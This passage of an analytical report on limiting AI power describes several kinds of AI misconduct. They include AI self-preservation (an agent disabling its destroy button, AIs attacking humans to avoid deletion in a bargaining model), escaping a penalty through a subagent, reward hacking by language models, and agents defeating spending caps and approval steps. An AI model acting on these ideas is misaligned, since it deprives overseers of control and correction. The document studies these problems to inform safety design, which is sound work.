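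Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, which suggests that quite different goals depend on many of the same things. But Krakovna and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by searching for the value that gave the best true performance, which takes side effects into account. A developer can't do that without knowing what the side effects will be.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much harder test, with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environment, cautioned that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

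In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded an agent for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The researchers used a single auxiliary goal because random goals over so many states would have been too hard to learn. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of that reward it could obtain, and 3.9 million more learning the real task with the penalty. The main comparison was with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

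| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | Somewhat higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should make rewards harder to earn. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, limited side effects better than AUP when the agent had to remove red cells and when there were more green cells. But where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the cruder penalty moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

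Here too, the agent's behaviour depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. In the main experiments, λ was raised gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

These are good results for avoiding damage, but they are weaker evidence about accumulation, because SafeLife has nothing like money or computing power for an agent to hoard and no off-switch to disable.

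### The subagent loophole

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent may be able to avoid the penalty by acting through something else. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact penalties of his own, argued in an online post, *Appendix*, that in many circumstances an agent can build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and that the second agent can then become very powerful.

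Suppose a robot's auxiliary goals all concern where it stands, and it builds a second robot with the same task but no penalty. The first robot can still reach the same squares, so its Q-values for those goals don't change and it receives no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which also carries no penalty, while the second robot does the task without restriction. The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because the second robot now exists whether or not the first one acts.

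With broader auxiliary goals, a powerful helper would change what the first robot could achieve. The robot could get around the penalty by building a helper committed to cancelling out any such change, for example by obstructing its maker just enough to keep the Q-values unchanged. It is unclear how much this commitment would restrict the helper. A designer could try to count the helper's power as the agent's own, but would then need a general rule for what counts as a helper, which is hard to write when the candidates include software, companies and people. An agent that can start other agents with a single command could use this loophole much more easily than a robot could.

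### Settling for enough

Another approach is to give the agent a less demanding objective. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing agent seems safer than a maximiser because it has no use for endless resources.

Drastic plans can also be good enough. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of earning $1,000. Selling some old furniture has a 95% chance, and breaking into a bank's payment system might have a 99% chance. Both plans are acceptable, and the objective doesn't favour selling the furniture. If the agent breaks ties by choosing the surest plan, it will break into the payment system. A third acceptable plan might be to write a program that makes as much money as it can, so a satisficer can create a maximiser.

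Choosing at random among the acceptable plans doesn't solve this either. In the earlier fork example with random rewards, an agent that picks at random among sufficiently good end states turns right three times in four, as often as a far-sighted maximiser does.

A satisficer has no preference for ordinary plans over strange ones. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added this preference in a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, contrasts the quantilizer with a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

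A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things a careful employee might do. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If no action has a negative cost, it follows that

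expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.1 and a trusted cost of 0.001, the expected cost is at most 0.01. For example, suppose one of a thousand equally likely actions is a disaster with a cost of 1. If the disaster scores highest, a maximiser always chooses it. The quantilizer chooses at random among the hundred highest-scoring actions, so it causes the disaster 1% of the time.

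The limit applies to each choice, so over a hundred choices the expected cost could reach 1. The protection also weakens as the job gets harder. If only one trusted action in a million would succeed, q has to be about a millionth, and an expected cost of 0.001 for trusted actions then gives a limit of 1,000. If the trusted people routinely raise money and hire staff, the quantilizer may well do so too, because the method limits how far the agent departs from ordinary conduct rather than how much it gathers.

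A similar method can help when the reward signal is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that spreads its time over all the states that appear to give a reward of at least δ, instead of seeking the highest reward. Suppose δ is 0.9, and 5 out of 100 such states are corrupt and give no true reward. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 95/100, or 0.855. A maximiser might spend all its time in a corrupt state and get no true reward.

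In practice, a developer would have to learn the trusted distribution from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies an agent that is closely related to the quantilizer and is penalised for departing from a trusted policy. It finds that this safeguard can fail if the developer has only a learned imitation of that policy. It proposes using a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do. The drawback is that the agent may sometimes refuse to act.

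### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that has nothing to gain from power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. The agent maximises only its reward in the current episode, which is settled before its actions can affect anything outside the room.

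This design combines isolation with a limit on how far ahead the agent cares, but it works only if the agent understands its own situation. An agent might believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, which somebody outside could alter later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting the number changed. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode, since simulating the outside world should take more memory than simulating the room alone. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β below 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024.

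They call a model benign if, in that model, an episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. In the long run, the agent also earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some of the early episodes.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

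- The true world, in full, must be among the models the agent considers. This makes the agent far too slow to build.
- Accurate models that are not benign must need more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is slight. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simple games and control tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

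The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it does not rule out dangerous behaviour while the agent is still learning. The agent can influence the operator, who is inside the room, throughout. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones, and regard this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error. The design excludes much of what companies want from agents, such as running a project for weeks or using the internet.

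### Rewarding human power instead

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham reward the agent for the power that people have, instead of penalising it for its own. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a person's power depends on how many different goals they could achieve, whatever they actually want. The agent estimates the probability that the person could achieve each possible goal, squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

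The agent then combines everyone's power in a way that protects the weakest. For two people with powers I₁ and I₂, the total at a given moment depends on −(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂), where higher is better. If each person has 1 bit, this expression equals −1. If the agent takes away the first person's only choice, leaving them with 0 bits, the expression falls below −1 no matter how much power the second person gains.

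Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and a square the person wanted to reach. The robot wasn't told which square this was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is encouraging, but the test was small, with only one person, one robot and one door.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the objective from axioms and works out how an agent would behave in simple situations. The agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. For example, it would ask once if the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and is fairly patient. It would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

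Given a pause button and a destroy button, the agent would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might disable the pause button too if it expected people to press it often or considered its own help very valuable. It might also mislead people about one another if that helped them coordinate. The objective doesn't limit the agent's own power either. For example, an agent doing research might share all its findings but be the only one able to understand some of them. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too. It clearly is for anyone who wants to limit the worst an agent could do, since the agent's model of what helps people may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to break the approach and for larger tests with real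 people.

### From small worlds to large models

The agents in these experiments could not copy themselves, hire anyone or buy computing power. The gridworlds therefore provide little evidence about the subagent loophole, which is probably the most serious objection to AUP. They also can't show what happens when an agent understands that it is being penalised and looks for ways to avoid the penalty.

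Such penalties are also hard to use in practice. Nobody knows how to calculate the most that a large language model with access to a company's computers could achieve towards a random goal. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent that keeps a website running. And a model trained with a penalty may not keep avoiding what the penalty covered, especially if it can tell tests from real use. Developers who don't want a language model to acquire resources more often tell it so in written rules than train it with a penalty.

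In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers. This restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks. But larger penalties may not be enough if a model is searching for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes tests in which models earned points for some outcomes and lost them for others, such as 100 points for having an account suspended. The researchers varied the deductions from nothing to 20 times their normal size. Heavier penalties narrowed or slowed the models' search for loopholes, but didn't fundamentally change what the models were optimising for.

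## Bargaining models of whether AI systems should own things

A law against AI ownership is meant to keep an AI system from building a power base of its own by setting the limit on what it can accumulate at zero. A penalty for gaining power tries to change what an agent does, whereas this law only denies it the legal means to keep what it gains. An agent that cannot hold property cannot save its earnings. If it cannot sign contracts, it cannot make a server company keep a promise, and if it cannot run a company, it cannot direct the company's property. Everything it uses then belongs to some person or firm that can take it away.

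The limit applies to legal title, not control. An agent with the password to a company's bank account can spend the money without owning it, and a human accomplice can hold property on the agent's behalf. Title still matters, because courts will help the rightful owner recover the money but won't help the agent keep it.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems are not legal persons, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) records that the legislature passed SB 837, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026)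 reports that the governor signed it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an online analysis, counts twelve states that have had such bills since 2022, and only these four have passed them.

Other bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and it received a "do pass" recommendation in April. A Missouri bill cleared its second House committee that spring, according to LexBlog. In September, a Kentucky representative proposed a law to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

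Ohio's more detailed proposal, H.B. 469, would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The leadership ban would close an obvious loophole, in which an AI runs a company that owns the property. The bill went to a House committee, and The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June 2026.

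Present AI systems own nothing, so these laws mainly stop courts from recognising AI ownership later. The Regulatory Review calls them premature and too categorical, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* advises lawmakers not to make a lasting decision yet. However, a later legislature could repeal any of these laws.

Supporters often argue that humans should remain responsible for what AI systems do. Representative Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, wants courts to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (News From The States, *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Pope Leo XIV (2026) argued similarly in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to a Vatican meeting on AI. He said that machines are tools rather than persons, and that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility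 and leave injured people up against a faceless entity.

A company could put its riskiest work in the name of an AI with no money, so that a victim who won in court would collect nothing. But lawmakers could prevent this by making developers liable for any damages their AI systems cannot pay. The argument from responsibility therefore does not establish whether AI ownership would make a catastrophe more likely.

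### Why both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that denying AI systems property makes them more dangerous. They propose giving advanced systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. They have in mind AIs that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and have moderate power, meaning they might win a fight with humanity but would run a real risk of losing.

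The argument starts from today's law. A developer owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the developer if the AI resists. The developer has a good reason to delete or retrain the AI, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, and it cannot achieve its goals if it happens.

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as players in a game where each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AIs when humans do it, and means permanently removing people's power to interfere when AIs do it. In each cell of the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

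| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

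The result of Salib and Goldstein's model depends more on the order of the payoffs than on their size. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that war destroys value, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't change the result, because they already expect to be deleted.

A bare right not to be deleted works only with some payoffs. Humans could still make the AIs work for them but would have to treat them better, which the model represents by moving 1,500 points from humans to AIs. The AIs then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so they obey. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no transfer can give the AIs more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. Honouring the right also leaves humans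 with less than they could get by breaking it, so the AIs have reason to doubt that it will last.

### How trade changes the game

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If no court will enforce the deal, each side does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back, so they don't trade. If courts award damages for cheating, each side does best by keeping the deal, and in Salib and Goldstein's model each gets 3 points from an honest trade. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could take its payment. It needs the right to sue so that people can't extort its services by threatening to destroy it.

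No court could enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attack might leave no courts. But the two sides can trade many times and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

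Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks. The game therefore has two equilibria, and peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals people's intent to cooperate.

They also argue that rational players will favour trade because it yields so much more, but this requires more trades than their threshold suggests. An AI that considers humans equally likely to attack or trade expects 3,000 from attacking, the average of 1,000 and 5,000. It expects half the value of a peaceful future from trading, so trading is better only if that future is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades. In the smaller example in their appendix, peace is worth 12, a one-sided attack 10 and mutual attack 2. The same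 calculation gives trading and attacking an equal expected value of 6, although they describe cooperation as the less risky equilibrium.

The model also ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but with enough discounting, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points (3/0.001). An AI that is impatient, or that expects people to cancel its rights, might therefore still attack.

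### Goals, power and enforcement

The model applies only to AIs that have goals of their own. An AI without them has no use for property and no reason to attack, so giving it property does not make people safer. The model also treats all people as one player, although their interests differ. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a company gets the benefit of shutting down an AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

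The balance of power affects the terms of peace as well as its chances. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%. If the AIs instead have a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, they expect about 90% from fighting, and people expect less than 5%. Peace is still possible, but only if the AIs get more than about 90%.

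The AIs must also continue to gain from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein argue that this can happen even if AIs are better at every job, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she is better off paying an accountant $300 to do them in an hour. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for more valuable work. But if the AI is short of energy, which people need to live, it does better by taking their supply than by employing them.

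There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is weaker for AIs, which may be able to copy themselves and grow in power much faster than any human trading partner.

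Finally, the rights have to last, and people could tax AI property until it was worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies cannot vote either, yet governments seldom do this to them because it would destroy the benefits of trade. But they note in a footnote that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of Jewish merchants even though this damaged Portugal's commerce.

### Wealth that compounds

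An AI with property could invest its earnings in computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed peace. In the model, both sides gain 3 points from every trade, so neither gets ahead. In real trades, one side can gain more than the other, and its profits can compound. If AIs owned 0.1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they could peacefully come to own half of the total in about 45 years.

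The model also fixes a successful attacker's total at 5,000 points, no matter when it attacks. An AI that attacked after 10,000 trades would end up with 5,000 points even though it had already earned 30,000. A real attacker would probably keep its earnings and seize more from a richer opponent. Only the prospect of future trade would then deter it from attacking.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the risk if they turned a moderately powerful AI into one that had nothing to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade. They reply that the same AI would attack anyway without rights, so at worst rights delay the conflict, though the delay could make it harder for people to win. This reply depends on the claim that an AI without rights would attack by default.

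They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and might have to report how they used their computing power. They would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. The penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Fines could deter an AI that owns property because it has something to lose.

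These duties restrict what AIs may do with their wealth, but not how much they may own. A cap on wealth would address compounding more directly, but it could bring back the original dilemma. If AIs can never gain more than 4,000 points from trade, attacking for 5,000 becomes the better choice. A cap on savings would be less risky than a cap on total earnings, because an AI could keep trading as long as it spent the proceeds on its goals.

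### When every system stays within its limit

Even if every AI system obeyed its limit, AI systems together could still displace people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that current trends and incentives could be enough to make people lose influence over the economy and other central institutions, even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.

A cap on what each AI system may own does not limit what AI systems own in total. With a cap of $10,000, a billion systems could together hold $10 trillion. Spending limits on individual agents have the same gap. A ban on AI ownership also leaves a gap. If people own every company but AI systems do the work and make the decisions, most people have lost their jobs and much of their bargaining power, even though no AI owns anything. The owners may gain power instead, which is a separate danger.

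*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread AI use could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities. Because no single agent or event causes this harm, the paper argues that much of the response has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario and identifies its assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who lose their jobs can vote for restrictions or go on strike, and either could slow the process. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so this protection weakens as automation spreads.

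Salib and Goldstein suggest a more hopeful possibility, that as automation makes some goods cheaper, work that still depends on people may take up a larger share of the economy, much as other sectors grew relative to farming and manufacturing in the twentieth century. This could keep people's incomes up, but it wouldn't necessarily give them influence. For example, a well-paid technician who maintains an AI's servers may have no say in what the AI does.

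*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends moderating the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's. One way to do this would be to cap the share of a country's wealth that AI systems control. Regulators would have to measure that share and divide the allowance among companies, which would have an incentive to under-report how much their AI systems control. A ban on AI ownership could make the share harder to measure, because everything an AI controlled would appear in the accounts as somebody else's property.

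## What limits on chemicals, nuclear material and pathogens have achieved

Regulators of dangerous materials have spent decades measuring what companies hold and catching those that under-report it, as a regulator of AI wealth would have to. Their record suggests that limits on quantity work well when the material is hard to copy and someone also looks for undeclared stocks.

### Inherently safer plants

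In 1974, a leak at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, formed a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded and killed 28 people. The plant converted only a small part of its raw material on each pass, so it kept a large stock of hot liquid circulating under pressure. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the lesson in *Inherently Safer Plants* as "what you don't have, can't leak."

Kletz wanted engineers to remove hazards instead of adding equipment to control them. A water spray protects against fire only if someone or something turns it on. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to replace it. Using a non-flammable material removes the fire hazard itself.

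Kletz first called the basic strategies intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, later put them in plainer words, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*.

| Move | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep less of the hazardous material | Use up a toxic ingredient as fast as the plant makes it |
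| Substitute | Use something less hazardous | Disinfect water with ultraviolet light instead of chlorine |
| Moderate | Use the material in a milder form or milder conditions | Dilute it or refrigerate it |
| Simplify | Remove needless complexity | Move two valves from different floors to the same place |

These designs can save money because smaller stocks need smaller equipment, but companies have adopted them slowly. Kletz gives the example of Higee, a compact rotating machine that can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Distillation is a small part of a project's cost, so managers saw little reason to risk a delay with unfamiliar machinery.

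### Bhopal

Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, used methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid. The authorities first approved the plant only to mix pesticides from ingredients such as MIC, which it imported in fairly small quantities. Competition then led the company to make its own ingredients, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank and reacted with the MIC. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* reports that staff had moved the refrigeration elsewhere, the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was inactive, and the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service. The emergency water curtain was corroded and too small for such a leak. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped and killed close to 3,800 people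 almost immediately, though *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites figures of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days.

The plant didn't need to store MIC, which was only an intermediate in making the pesticide. If it had used the MIC as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. That leak would have been thousands of times smaller than the actual one, even with all of those defences out of order. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese chemical companies already refused to store MIC in large tanks.

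Many companies cut their stocks drastically after Bhopal. But a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Bayer CropScience later owned, still held about 200,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC). In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers within 80 feet of an MIC tank. A year later, Bayer promised to reduce its stock to 40,000 pounds, according to ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study*. *Big MIC Reduction Promised at Bayer CropScience Plant* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reported that the reduction was part of a $25 million safety investment. This was a cut of 80%, but the remaining 18 tonnes or so would still be over 40% of what escaped at Bhopal. Bayer stopped making MIC in 2011, after residents sued and a court halted the restart of production.

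The National Academy of Sciences found that none of Bayer's alternatives was best in every respect. Making methyl isocyanate (MIC) only as needed would have removed the risk of a catastrophic release, but it would have required a major redesign and given a less pure product. The process Bayer chose stored more MIC but produced considerably less wastewater. Such choices are easiest before a company has built the plant and promised customers a particular product. The same is probably true of AI agents, since a company that has built its business around an agent with broad access will find it hard to take that access away.

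### Thresholds and how companies respond

American federal rules require the owner of a process that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance to prepare a risk management plan, among other duties, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The rules do not cap how much of the substance the plant may hold.

The European Union's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976, sort sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Operators in both tiers must prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, as IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) explains, and those in the upper tier have further duties. A site holding liquefied petroleum gas enters the lower tier at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200, according to the gas supplier Flogas' *Seveso Directives*. The European Commission's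 Joint Research Centre counted about 8,500 sites under an earlier version of the rules, roughly half of them in the lower tier.

Thresholds for the same chemical vary widely. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Extraordinarily hazardous substance list* (2023) listed methyl isocyanate (MIC) at 100 pounds, or 45 kg. The EU's upper tier starts at 150 kg, and the American federal threshold is 10,000 pounds, a hundred times New Jersey's. MIC is equally toxic everywhere, so regulators must also have weighed cost and acceptable risk.

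A threshold gives companies a reason to hold slightly less than the threshold amount. According to the EPA, the American environmental regulator, a plant must deregister within six months if its only covered process falls below the threshold because production has dropped. This rewards trivial reductions as well as real ones. A plant that cuts its stock of methyl isocyanate from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 leaves the programme, though its worst possible leak shrinks by only 2%. The total of registered stocks then falls by 10,100 pounds, even though the plant holds only 200 pounds less.

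*Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds* (Bennear, 2005) studied how companies respond to regulatory thresholds under a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Trade publications openly advise companies on how to stay below a threshold. One option is to ask the state to write a lower limit into the plant's permit. EHS Daily Advisor's *Are you close?* warns that such a limit is not enforceable in practice without records, such as receipts for every addition to a tank and a logbook of its contents.

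The EU closes one loophole by adding up the different substances at a site, each as a share of its own threshold. A site with 30 tonnes of petroleum gas (threshold 50) and 3 tonnes of hydrogen (threshold 5) is at 60% of each threshold, which adds up to 120%, so the rules apply. A rule for AI agents could combine compute, money and permissions in the same way, although there is no agreed way to convert between them.

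Companies can also move a hazard instead of removing it. A plant that stores less may need more deliveries, and the National Academy of Sciences points out that towns along the route are usually less prepared for a leak than the town with the plant. Similarly, a cap on the data each AI agent may hold could lead a company to keep the same data in a shared store that every agent can query.

New Jersey has had more success by making companies look for alternatives. Since 2008 it has required every site covered by its toxic-catastrophe law to review safer technology, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022). Nearly 300 water and wastewater plants switched from chlorine to safer methods over about a decade, according to the teachers' union NJEA. Switching removes the chlorine entirely, which is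 better than keeping just under 500 pounds of it. However, the union is a partner of the group that campaigned for the rule, and its figure doesn't show how many plants would have switched anyway.

Disasters are rare, so it is hard to prove that such rules prevent them. In February 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed loosening the federal programme, partly to remove burdens where no specific data showed that the standards reduced accidental releases. Former EPA staff objected in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) that the changes would weaken prevention. Limits on AI will probably face the same demand for evidence, with even fewer accidents to learn from.

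### From chemical plants to machine learning

Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) applied inherently safe design to AI. This approach removes a hazard from a system, as when an engineer leaves hydrogen out of an airship. The hazard that concerned Varshney was a model that relies on quirks of its training data and fails when conditions change. For example, a model might learn to diagnose pneumonia from the brand of the X-ray machine. Varshney proposed using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) later added that explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

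This approach removes a source of error, but it doesn't limit what an agent can gather. Kletz's advice to minimise stocks is closer to an accumulation limit. An agent that needs last month's invoices can have access to those rather than the whole archive, and its password can expire when the task ends. This is similar to a plant using up MIC as it makes it. If somebody hijacks the agent, it can leak only those invoices.

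The comparison with chemicals fails once information gets out, because an agent that sends a file elsewhere still has it, while shipping methyl isocyanate (MIC) out of a plant reduces the plant's stock. Files are so easy to copy that deleting one copy may not reduce the danger at all. An agent with a payment account may also be able to obtain more of whatever it lacks, which a stored chemical cannot do.

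### Critical mass and double contingency

The critical mass of a nuclear material is the clearest example of a dangerous quantity. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface to keep the reaction going. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. At the critical mass, each split causes on average one more, and the reaction sustains itself.

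For a bare metal sphere, the critical mass is about 50 kg of uranium-235 or 10 kg of plutonium-239. It is lower if something around the sphere reflects neutrons back. Less than 1 kg of either can be enough when dissolved in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split atoms. But a thin enough column of the same solution cannot reach criticality, however much it holds, because too many neutrons escape through its sides.

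Nuclear plants also follow the double contingency principle, which requires at least two unlikely, independent and simultaneous changes in conditions before a criticality accident is possible. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan bypassed two protections with a single shortcut, which showed that the protections were not independent. To save time, they poured about 16 kg of uranium into a wide tank, when the limit was 2.4 kg and the approved process used a narrow column. The chain reaction lasted about 20 hours, and two of the workers died.

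Applying the principle to an agent that handles payments would mean giving it both a spending cap and a separate approval step. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But an agent that is trying to get money out may attack both. If an agent that beats the cap can also beat the approval step half the time, the combined failure rate is one in 2,000. A safety calculation that works for uranium can therefore be far too optimistic for a system that can plan ways around its safeguards.

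A single limit can be misleading because the critical mass of uranium depends on its shape and surroundings. The safe amount of compute for an AI agent likewise depends on what the agent can do with it. Physicists can calculate the critical mass for a given arrangement, but nobody can yet calculate the safe amount of compute for an AI system.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which somebody could possibly make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In the 1990s, critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a skilled designer could make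 a small bomb with as little as 1 kg, so even for nuclear material the dangerous quantity depends partly on skill.

Operators keep accounts for nuclear material much as a bank does for money. At the end of each period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

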